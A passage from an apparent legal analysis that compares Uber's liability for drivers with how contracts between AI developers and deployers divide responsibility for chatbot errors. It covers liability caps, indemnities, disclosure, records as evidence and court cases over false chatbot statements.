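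| Directive implemented | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia |
| Existing laws gave platform workers employment status | Cyprus and Malta |
| Parts of the directive in force | Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden |
| No draft law published | Eight countries, including Denmark and Germany |

About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, according to Haász. Simet and Bacciarelli, who give the count of countries without a draft, add that France's labour minister had already admitted it would be late. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Until their governments act, workers in most of the EU depend on existing national law. That can be enough. In Spain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees. But getting such a ruling often takes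 years of litigation.

### Liability for appearances

In the United States, injured customers' claims rest mainly on tort law; neither the directive nor the ABC test was written for them. The largest group of cases concerns sexual violence. *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* (Brown, 2026) counts nearly 3,400 federal lawsuits by passengers who accuse Uber drivers of assault or harassment, and more than 500 in California's state courts. Judge Charles Breyer oversees the federal cases. The courts try a few "bellwether" cases first to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

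The first trial, in a San Francisco state court in September 2025, concerned an assault in 2016. Before the trial began, the judge dismissed the claim that Uber was liable for the driver's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026). The jury could therefore consider only Uber's own conduct. It found that Uber's safety practices were negligent but not a substantial factor in the assault, so Uber owed the passenger nothing.

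A federal jury in Arizona reached almost the opposite result in February 2026. Jaylynn Dean said her driver had raped her during a trip in 2023. Her lawyers argued that Uber had put profit before women's safety and that its app was defective because it did not require dashboard cameras or let women ask for female drivers. JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* reports that Uber's software had rated the risk of the trip at 0.81 out of 1 and that Uber sent the car without a warning. The jury still rejected the claims of negligence and defective design.

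It nevertheless awarded her $8.5 million under the doctrine of apparent agency, which makes a company liable for a contractor if the company's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the contractor was acting for it. Dean's lawyers pointed to advertisements that invited people to ride with Uber and trust its commitment to safety. One juror said afterwards that it was easy to see why she would think the driver was an Uber employee. The lawyers had asked for $24 million in compensation and $120 million in punitive damages, but the jury awarded no punitive damages.

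A company's denial that a driver works for it carries less weight under apparent agency, which depends on what the customer could reasonably believe. The company name in the advertisement therefore matters more than the driver's classification in the contract. A company that wants passengers to trust its brand may struggle to argue later that they should have known the driver was independent. The doctrine also applies outside transport, so lawyers may try it against businesses that sell another company's AI model under their own name.

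Apparent agency does not require proof that the company could have prevented the harm, which makes it useful to victims but also limits what the Arizona verdict shows. Uber said the verdict affirmed that it had "acted responsibly", and the jury did side with the company on the claims about its own conduct. According to *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable* (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026), Uber planned to appeal against the finding of apparent agency. It argues that Judge Breyer gave the jury the wrong instructions.

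An appeal could also raise the more general question of whether a company is liable for an agent who acts against its interests, as a driver who assaults a passenger plainly does. Michael Green, a professor of tort law, told Bloomberg Law that in many states it is not, but that the law may be changing in victims' favour. In 2025 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, amended its Restatement of Torts to include a rule that employers can be liable for sexual assaults by employees. Courts often follow the Restatement but do not have to.

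### Duties that a carrier cannot pass on

The second federal trial, in North Carolina in April 2026, relied on the much older rule that a common carrier, a business that offers to transport the public for payment, owes its passengers a duty of safe carriage. Breyer ruled before the trial that Uber was a common carrier under North Carolina law, citing its advertising and its control over rides. A carrier remains responsible for its passengers' safety even if it hires someone else to drive, so Uber would be in breach if a driver assaulted a passenger, whether the driver was an employee or a contractor.

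The passenger in this case said her driver grabbed her thigh in 2019 as she was about to get out of the car. The jury found Uber liable but awarded only $5,000. Breyer had limited the damages to the 24 hours around the incident, so the jury could not compensate her for any lasting distress. Uber said the award should bring the other cases "back to reality". Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, drew the opposite lesson, telling the *New York Times* that this was supposed to be one of Uber's stronger cases. Brown reports that Uber planned to appeal this verdict too.

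A passenger who relies on carrier status rather than apparent agency does not need to prove what she believed about the driver. But carrier status depends on state law. In Florida, for example, ride-hailing companies are not common carriers by statute.

Uber settled the third federal case, brought by a Texas woman, in October 2026, just before opening statements (Law360, *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*). The settlement came less than 48 hours after jury selection (Co-lead Plaintiffs' Counsel, *Uber Settles Background Check Sexual Assault Case*, 2026). It may have been a good result for her, but it left the thousands of other passengers without a ruling on Uber's background checks. So far, federal juries have made Uber pay for what its drivers did, but none has found that Uber itself was careless.

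### A death on the motorway and Proposition 22

A $40 million award made public in September 2026 concerned a more ordinary wrong, a driver's negligence. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) describes the case. Emily Normandin-Parker, 23, had booked a ride home in southern California for herself and a friend after a night out. The friend vomited, and the driver stopped in the area between the motorway and a ramp, where he argued with her outside the car. Traffic struck and killed Normandin-Parker, and the driver left and called Uber from the next exit about a cleaning fee.

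Uber's terms required arbitration, so her parents took the claim to Richard Stone, a retired judge. Stone acknowledged that none of the witnesses was entirely credible and that some details of her last moments were missing. But he found that the driver had been negligent in stopping there and abandoning two passengers he knew were drunk. He held Uber vicariously liable and made the company and the driver jointly responsible for paying each parent $20 million, so the parents do not have to depend on what the driver can afford.

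Uber argued that it was a technology platform connecting riders with independent drivers. California's Proposition 22 allows Uber to treat drivers as contractors, but Stone rejected the idea that this freed the company from liability for the death. Under his approach, the law can define what Uber owes its drivers and still leave open what it owes passengers.

Each side can draw an argument from the measure's wording. It describes a qualifying driver as "an independent contractor and not an employee or agent", which helps Uber because vicarious liability usually depends on employment or agency. But it applies that label "with respect to the app-based driver's relationship with a network company", which suggests that the label was meant only for dealings between the driver and the company. The narrower reading fits the measure better, since the measure mainly concerns pay, benefits and working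 conditions. Under that reading, a victim would still have to show that Uber had enough control over the driver to be liable.

Uber said that Stone was wrong. His award sets no precedent, so another arbitrator could read Proposition 22 differently. The award is public because the parents' lawyers released it.

### Workers, passengers and bystanders

The rules protect different people, and success under one often leaves somebody else without a claim.

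| Rule | Worker seeking pay or holiday | Injured passenger | Injured pedestrian or cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker status, as in *Aslam* | Yes | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Presumption of employment | Yes | Only indirectly, if employee status makes the platform liable for the driver | Only indirectly, for the same reason |
| Operator must contract as principal | No | Yes | No |
| Apparent agency | No | Yes, if she reasonably took the driver for the company's representative | Normally no |
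| Common carrier's duty | No | Yes, in states that treat the platform as a carrier | Normally no |
| Vicarious liability for the driver's negligence | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an Uber driver on his way to collect a passenger knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist is not Uber's passenger and did not rely on its advertising. Unless she can prove that Uber itself was careless or persuade a court to hold it vicariously liable, she can recover only from the driver's assets and whatever insurance covers the trip. She has an advantage over Normandin-Parker's parents, though, because she never accepted Uber's terms and so can normally sue in open court. If the accident happened in California, an appeal in her case could decide what Proposition 22 means for everyone else.

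## How contracts and information divide responsibility behind an AI API

A bank that wants a chatbot usually accepts an AI developer's standard terms, much as a driver accepts Uber's. The terms set how much the bank and the developer can recover from each other if the chatbot goes wrong, but not what either company owes the bank's customer.

Large businesses can sometimes negotiate better terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow amendments that both sides sign, and companies rarely publish such deals. The standard terms are therefore a better guide to a small deployer's position than to a global bank's.

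### Warranties and liability caps

OpenAI introduced a new agreement for business customers in May 2025 and replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms. The replacement lifts the cap on liability in the same cases as the 2025 agreement (ConductAtlas, *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026). The table compares the 2025 agreement with Anthropic's terms.

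| Clause | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promises about quality | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | "As is" |
| Losses that neither side can claim | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions | Indirect losses, including lost profits, except under indemnities |
| Cap on other losses | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
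| Claims outside the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees | Indemnities |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the deployer covers | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims related to inputs and other data, or to a breach of the usage rules |
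| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and San Francisco for others |

"As is" means that the deployer takes the model with its faults. Under OpenAI's promise about documentation, the deployer may have a claim if a documented feature does not work. But if the chatbot works as described and wrongly tells a customer that she can repay her mortgage without a charge, the deployer probably has no claim, because OpenAI does not promise accurate answers.

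Even a deployer with a good claim faces the cap:

Maximum recovery = the smaller of (direct losses) and (fees paid in the previous 12 months)

Suppose the bank paid the developer £30,000 in fees over the year, and the chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 200 customers. The bank refunds each of them £4,000, or £800,000 in all. If it could prove the developer broke the contract and that the refunds were a direct loss, it would recover £30,000, less than 4 per cent of what it refunded. A start-up would recover even less if its product caused harm in the first month, when it might have paid the developer only a few hundred pounds.

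The cap also limits what the developer can claim from the deployer, but neither company applies it to indemnities. A deployer will therefore probably owe a developer the most when a third party sues the developer.

### Who pays when an outsider sues

Developers give their customers one kind of indemnity and demand another in return.

Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to protect their API customers against intellectual property claims. If a bank builds a chatbot on Anthropic's model and a publisher sues the bank because the chatbot copied its guide to mortgages, Anthropic promises to defend the bank and pay any judgment, whether the complaint concerns the chatbot's answer or the data that trained the model. Google Cloud also covers both training data and generated output, and its list of covered services includes generally available Gemini models that customers reach through one of its APIs.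 None of these promises covers a bank whose customer sues over a false statement about her mortgage.

Even the protection for intellectual property may be narrower than it looks. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude cases in which the deployer should have known that the output was infringing, ignored a safety feature or had no right to use the input. They also exclude output that the deployer used "in combination with" products OpenAI did not supply. Read literally, that covers almost every product built on an API, because such products combine the model with other software. A court might read the exclusion more narrowly to avoid making the protection worthless. Anthropic's version of this exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

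The indemnity that developers demand can be much broader. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the deployer had to cover any outsider's claim related to its application. If the bank's customer sued OpenAI, the bank would owe OpenAI its reasonable legal fees and any damages, without a cap. The clause made no exception for harm caused by OpenAI's own negligence, although courts in some places will not apply an indemnity to such harm unless the wording is clear. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud customers must likewise defend Google if someone sues over the customers' data or applications.

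Anthropic asks deployers for a narrower indemnity, which does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. But the deployer must cover claims "related to" inputs, which include whatever its users type. This can be read to cover only complaints about the input itself, such as that a user pasted in someone else's medical records. It can also be read to cover nearly any complaint about an answer, because every answer responds to an input.

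In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, examined several developers' terms and found that they gave no assurances about quality, reliability or accuracy. That is still largely true. The main improvement for deployers has been protection against intellectual property claims, which Anthropic extended to its API customers in January 2024, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*.

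OpenAI's later revisions helped deployers in some ways and hurt them in others. Its earlier *Business Terms* did not protect customers from intellectual property claims that arose from their failure to follow the agreement or the law. The 2025 agreement dropped that general exclusion. But it also extended the deployer's own indemnity from claims about inputs to claims about "Customer Content", which the earlier terms had defined as inputs and outputs together. The 12-month cap stayed the same.

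### Duties to check, warn and supervise

Anthropic requires deployers to judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them. Deployers must also warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. This warning suits a writing assistant better than a bank's chatbot, which the bank offers so that customers can get answers without reading their mortgage agreements. A customer who checks every answer against her agreement has little need for the chatbot.

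OpenAI's 2025 agreement made the deployer "solely responsible" for all use of the model's output and for judging its accuracy. OpenAI also removed the clause's earlier mention of human review "as appropriate" that year. Its November 2026 terms brought back a duty to supervise for agentic features, which act on a customer's behalf. Customers who use them must set suitable limits, review what the software does and answer for the results.

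Deployers must also make their own users follow the developer's rules. OpenAI held deployers responsible for everything end users did through their applications, and could require deployers to suspend a user who broke the rules. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited products likely to attract anyone under 18, and use in clinical practice or for medical advice. A later version also rules out medical and safety-critical uses, according to ConductAtlas.

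Such bans can prevent harm if deployers obey them, and they also give the developer a defence. If a clinic ignores the ban and a patient is hurt, the developer can point out that it prohibited the use and may also be able to claim an indemnity. The defence is weaker if the developer knows that many customers ignore the ban but does nothing.

Developers still sell products for some risky fields. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet it sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. In its terms, it tells clinicians to verify the output and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about patients. The product may still be useful under those conditions, but busy clinicians are responsible for catching its mistakes.

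### What a contract cannot do

A contract can shift costs between the companies that signed it, but it cannot take away the rights of someone who didn't sign. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the resulting toxic gas injures his neighbour. She never agreed to the developer's terms, so if she has a valid claim against the developer, the 12-month cap does not reduce it.

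The contract matters once the developer has paid her. Suppose the court awards her £100,000 and finds the developer 60 per cent to blame. Without an indemnity, the developer could normally recover £40,000 from the shop as a contribution. With an indemnity as broad as OpenAI's in 2025, it could try to recover the full £100,000 and its legal costs. If the shop can pay, the developer may bear none of the loss, even though it was mostly at fault. If the shop is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the developer bears the whole loss.

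The neighbour is no worse off in either case, but other victims may be. A small shop that has to reimburse the developer for one injury could run out of money before it compensates the next person. Its insurance may not cover this reimbursement, because some policies exclude liabilities that a business takes on only by contract.

The deployer can also set terms for the end user, including a warning or a limit on liability, and these may affect her claim unless the law voids them. In some products, she now has a contract with the developer too. For example, OpenAI lets other companies' apps offer "Sign in with ChatGPT", which connects a user's ChatGPT account to the app. She would have accepted OpenAI's terms when she opened the account, though those terms may not govern harm caused by the other company's app.

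### Control that stays with the developer

Although the contracts make the deployer responsible for the model's answers, the developer keeps a lot of control over those answers. It trains the model and builds in safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid deployers to reverse-engineer their services. Deployers can adjust some safeguards within limits the developer sets. In 2024 Google told deployers to lower its safety settings only if their product needed it, and reserved the right to review applications that did so.

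The developer also decides when to change the model. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and those leaving had to give 30 days' notice. According to ConductAtlas, the 2026 version has the same deadline. An update that preserved every feature but made the model worse at reading mortgage agreements might not count as a reduction, so the bank could learn of the problem from its own customers.

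When a developer retires a model altogether, the bank has to move to another one. It can't predict much about the new model's behavior from its old test results. A careful deployer will repeat the tests, but it has to do so on the developer's schedule.

Developers also watch for misuse. Google's automated tools flag suspicious prompts, and authorised employees may examine them and ask the customer for an explanation, according to Google Cloud documentation. The customer can lose access for serious or repeated abuse. ConductAtlas reports that if a customer or one of its users breaks Google's acceptable use policy, the customer has 24 hours to fix the problem before Google can suspend it. In October 2024 Google added a separate suspension clause for generative AI safety and abuse, according to Google Cloud's list of changes.

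This monitoring is meant to catch people who are trying to do something forbidden. It would probably not flag an ordinary question about early repayment that gets a confident wrong answer. A developer may therefore be well placed to stop a fraudster who uses the bank's chatbot, yet not know that the chatbot is misleading honest customers.

Anthropic can suspend a deployer's access if it reasonably believes that the deployer or its users are breaking the rules, or if supplying that deployer would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. It can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. For a company whose only product depends on one model, suspension can be as serious as a closed account is for an Uber driver, although a deployer that has prepared can switch to a competitor's model.

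### Control that passes to the deployer

The deployer decides what to use the model for, which is often the most important decision. A bank that limits its chatbot to questions about branch opening hours runs little risk that it will invent a repayment term. If the bank allows questions about mortgages, it can have staff check the answers, or connect the chatbot to its records so that the model works from the customer's own agreement. The bank also decides who may use the chatbot and whether it can make payments as well as answer questions.

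These choices interact with the developer's. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe several ways the parts around a model can alter its answers. Some parts add information, such as the bank's documents. Others change the model's behaviour through instructions or further training, adapt answers to the user, block certain content or change how the answer is displayed. The developer sets basic constraints, the deployer adds its own, and the user's settings and conversation history may add more.

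A chain of AI services can turn a remark about a stressful day into a workplace mental health case. In one hypothetical case, a company offers its employees a chatbot for mental health support, and an employee writes that she feels overwhelmed. The software looks up her recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights, and passes them to another supplier's service, which classifies the case as a crisis. A model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report.

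Testing each part separately would not necessarily reveal the error. The database retrieved relevant messages, the classifier flagged signs of distress, and the model followed the crisis plan it received, but the combination caused the problem. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which it can be hard to tell which ingredient caused a bad taste. They call for audits of the whole chain as well as of the model. Their paper makes its argument through worked examples, so it does not establish how often harm arises this way.

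The example also shows that controlling a part is different from controlling the result. The company chose the parts and could have asked a nurse to read each case before the system filed a report. That check would have worked even if nobody at the company knew how the model or the classifier functioned, so a deployer cannot always blame complexity when a simple precaution was available.

### The accountability horizon

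Researchers described the information problem before most businesses used chatbots. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses legal and technical analysis to examine systems that several organisations run together by passing data between them. It introduces the "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a participant cannot see. A company usually knows its immediate suppliers and customers, but may know nothing about the companies beyond them.

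Suppose the bank bought its chatbot from a software firm that used the developer's API. The bank might not know which model produced the answers. The developer would know the software firm but might not know that a bank was using the product for mortgages. The software firm would know both companies, but not how the developer trained the model or what the bank's staff told customers about the chatbot. Each company could therefore answer only some of the questions about the false statement.

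For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about the questions that responsible AI guidelines expect engineers to consider. The engineers often felt that they had neither the power nor the ability to deal with these questions, or that it was not their job. Many thought the work belonged to the person before or after them in the supply chain.

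Widder and Nafus traced this attitude partly to modularity, which means building software from separate, reusable parts. Modularity lets an engineer improve one part without understanding the whole product, which is one reason software companies can work so quickly. It also makes it easy to treat the product's effects as somebody else's concern. Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common the attitude is across the industry, but they do show that a sense of responsibility can weaken before any lawyer drafts a disclaimer. An engineer who never asks how customers will use a part cannot warn them about the risks of that use.

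The two papers point to different remedies. A duty to share information could help a company that cannot see beyond its horizon. But if its engineers can see a problem and regard it as someone else's job, more information may change little unless someone has a clear duty to act on it.

### What developers disclose

Public disclosure could let outsiders see more of what lies behind an AI API, but developers are disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, with one point for each item adequately disclosed. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The 2025 index substantially revised the indicators and added several companies, so part of the fall may reflect these changes. Still, most of the companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, including OpenAI (down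 14 points), Google (down 6) and Anthropic (down 5).

Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. The last two matter most for harm further down the chain. A bank considering a mortgage chatbot would want to know how many other businesses use the model for financial questions and what has gone wrong. If the developer does not publish this, each deployer may have to discover the same faults for itself.

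Test results are easier to find but hard to rely on. Wan and colleagues found that companies reported many evaluations of their models but often gave too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well on them but fail on new ones.

A company can disclose a lot despite commercial pressure to keep secrets. On the transparency index, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses tended to disclose more, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. The index covers only what companies tell the public, so a large deployer may learn more in private. A high score also does not mean that a model is safe.

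Outsiders also struggle to find out who supplies whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to search the web for news about 36 large model providers and their business relationships. They then used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. The map contains about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 excluding those that rarely appear. It includes chip makers, cloud companies, investors and businesses that build on the models.

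Cen and colleagues argue that such a map can help show where responsibility lies and where regulation would work best. It is less likely to help an individual victim, because public documents leave out private deals and the map is most complete around the large providers where the search began. Someone harmed by a small company's chatbot would start from that company, where the map is least complete.

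Contracts can keep the public from learning which developer supplies a deployer's model. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, neither side could make a public statement about the relationship without the other's written permission. Anthropic may name its customers publicly unless they opt out. A victim might therefore be able to look up one deployer's supplier but have to sue another deployer to learn whose model it used.

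### Who holds the records

To prove what went wrong, the bank's customer would need more than a screenshot of the false answer. She would also want records showing which instructions and documents the model received, which version produced the answer, and whether anyone had noticed similar errors before. Different companies normally hold these records.

| Evidence | Usual holder | Why it matters |
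|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The deployer, the customer if she saved it, and sometimes the developer or cloud company | It shows what she asked and what the chatbot told her. |
| Standing instructions and documents the software looked up | The deployer, and sometimes the developer or cloud company | They may show that the bank supplied an out-of-date list of charges. |
| Human review and earlier customer complaints | The deployer | They show what the bank knew and did. |
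| Model version and safety-filter activity | The developer or cloud company, and partly the deployer | They help an expert to reconstruct the answer. |
| Internal tests and reports from other deployers | The developer | They show whether the developer knew about the fault. |

The bank's records may be enough for a claim against the bank, but a claim that the developer was careless depends much more on the developer's internal tests and on other deployers' reports, which neither the customer nor the bank can see. OpenAI offered its business customers a copy of its latest independent audit reports once a year, but those audits examined security and would not reveal how often the model invented repayment terms.

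The developer may have no record of the conversation. When businesses bought Anthropic's models through Google's cloud in 2024, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use, but not the content (Anthropic, 2024). Google did not necessarily keep the content either. According to the Google Cloud documentation, it logged prompts for abuse monitoring but exempted customers with invoiced accounts, who are typically larger, and others could ask to opt out. These limits protect users' privacy, but they can leave the deployer with the only full record of its own mistake.

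If the developer does hold a copy, the deployer has some control over what happens to it. Anthropic treats inputs and outputs as the deployer's confidential information. It can disclose them if the law or a court requires it, but it must normally tell the deployer promptly and cooperate with efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. It must also destroy the information if the deployer asks, except for backups and whatever the law requires it to keep. A deployer that expects a lawsuit generally may not have evidence destroyed, but a customer may find it hard to prove that the deployer did so.

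Developers do not always disclose how long they keep records. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed enough about its data retention and deletion policy to earn the point for that indicator, while Anthropic did not.

A victim has the least time to secure evidence when the deployer becomes insolvent, which is also when she most needs a claim against the developer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed either side to terminate if the other became insolvent. OpenAI would then delete the customer's content within 30 days, unless the law required it to keep the data or the customer had agreed otherwise. ConductAtlas reports the same period in the 2026 version. If a chatbot company collapsed and OpenAI ended the agreement on 1 March, the conversations could be gone from OpenAI's systems by the end of the month. To prevent that, a victim would have to demand that OpenAI preserve them, which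 she could do only if she already knew that the chatbot ran on OpenAI's model.

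## What an injured person can claim from the deployer and the developer

A person misled by a company's chatbot will normally claim against that company first, because she knows its name, used its website, and may have a contract with it. To claim against the developer, she usually needs a rule that doesn't require a contract, and American courts developed most of those rules for physical goods. Courts have decided very few chatbot cases, and in most of them one company both trained the model and offered it to the public. Those cases can establish that somebody is liable for a chatbot's answers, but not how a court would divide liability between a developer and a separate company that uses its model through an API.

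### Companies answer for their own chatbots

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in that answer gave the real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

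The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

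The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. There is no evidence that the chatbot used another company's model through an API, and Air Canada did not try to blame a supplier.

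In April 2025, a German beauty clinic's chatbot stated that the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not. It also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued the clinic, which replied that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only texts from the clinic's website, none of which contained the error.

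In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic, holding that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. The association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. The court inferred that the clinic had enough control because, after the association complained, the clinic had the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a keyword filter, and the false answers stopped. The clinic was responsible even though nobody could explain how the chatbot had arrived at them.

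This is the decided case closest to that of a deployer with a separate supplier, and its reasoning would apply easily to a bank. A bank has considerable control over its chatbot's answers about repayment charges if it can stop them by adding an instruction, whoever trained the model. But Curia was a contractor that built the finished chatbot, neither it nor the developer of any underlying model was a party, and no patient sought compensation. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims or face fines, and to pay €260 towards the association's costs. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

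No American court appeared to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In California, a 2025 law known as AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue over each party's share of the fault, so a Californian bank sued over harm from its chatbot can still blame the developer.

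### False statements about other people

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled in a case where Google was both developer and deployer. Google trains the model behind AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, and also runs the search engine. Someone had searched for a publishing company's name together with the German word for a scam. The summary they received began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. The summary also linked the publisher to firms it had no connection with.

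German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, liable for other people's statements only after notice of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out why the court refused to treat the summaries in the same way:

- The summary presented its findings in its own words and under its own headings, so it went beyond displaying links.
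- Its most damaging claims appeared in none of the sources. The first source it cited did not mention the publisher.
- The owners of those source websites had not made the false claims, so the publisher could not sue them. If Google had only the limited duties of a search engine, the publisher might have had no adequate remedy.

Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court answered that the summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that Google could have compared the summary with its sources. The case leaves open whether Google is liable before anyone complains, because the publisher had already notified Google.

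The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That is a reasonable defence of an accurate summary, but it does not explain a claim that none of the sources contain. The publisher and a related company won an interim injunction but no damages. They lost on two of the statements they challenged, and Google can appeal.

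Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes from the ruling that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for what the system produces. The court did not have to go that far. It relied partly on the fact that Google alone controlled its algorithms. No company has sole control when a deployer's instructions and a developer's model together shape the answer. If a travel site's chatbot falsely accused a hotel of fraud, the hotel could sue the site, so a court would have less need to extend liability to the developer.

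A court in the US state of Georgia gave more weight to warnings. In 2023 a journalist using ChatGPT received a false answer that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon found out it was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss. OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, so this case did not involve two companies either.

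Someone who loses work because strangers believe a false summary would have a stronger claim than Walters. The security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that wrongly identified him as a sex offender.

American defendants may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information somebody else provided. Under this law, a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) think AI companies probably cannot rely on Section 230, because a chatbot composes a new answer. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also considers the defence unlikely to succeed, and adds that claimants are avoiding it by suing over the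 product's design.

A deployer has a slightly better argument than a developer, because it can say another company's model provided the text. But under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is its provider. A bank that writes a chatbot's instructions and supplies its documents has arguably helped create the answer.

### Whose name is on the product

The Arizona jury that ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million relied on apparent agency, which depends on what the defendant led the customer to believe. A bank's chatbot carries the bank's logo, appears on its website and talks about its mortgages, so a customer would naturally take the answers as coming from the bank. She may never have heard of the developer, which has done nothing to make her think it vouches for the answers. Under this doctrine, her claim is therefore against the bank, as the deployer.

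Uber's passengers trust the name of the company that also manages the drivers. With an AI chatbot, customers may know only the small shop that deploys it, not the developer that can change the model. A claim of apparent agency against the developer is stronger if the developer lets the shop advertise the chatbot as the developer's own assistant. Saying that the chatbot is "powered by" the developer's model gives the claim less support, since people do not usually expect the maker of a laptop's processor to answer for the whole laptop.

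In many cases the customer can claim against the deployer without relying on apparent agency. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in unexpected ways. On that view the bank has made the false statement itself, much as if it had sent a letter with the wrong figure. Apparent agency is more useful when an outside company runs the service, for instance when a hospital puts its name on an online triage desk that a contractor operates.

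Under product liability law, a company that sells another manufacturer's product under its own brand is liable as if it had made the product. Suppose a toy company sells a talking bear under its own name, using a developer's model, and the bear tells a child to put a battery in her mouth. If the bear is defective, the toy company cannot avoid liability by pointing out that it did not train the model. The child's parents may still want to sue the developer, especially if the toy company is bankrupt.

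### Is a model a product?

A product liability claim does not require a contract with the manufacturer, so it is one of an injured person's most promising claims against a developer. But it applies only to products, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines mainly as commercially distributed tangible property. The definition excludes services, though other things can qualify if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

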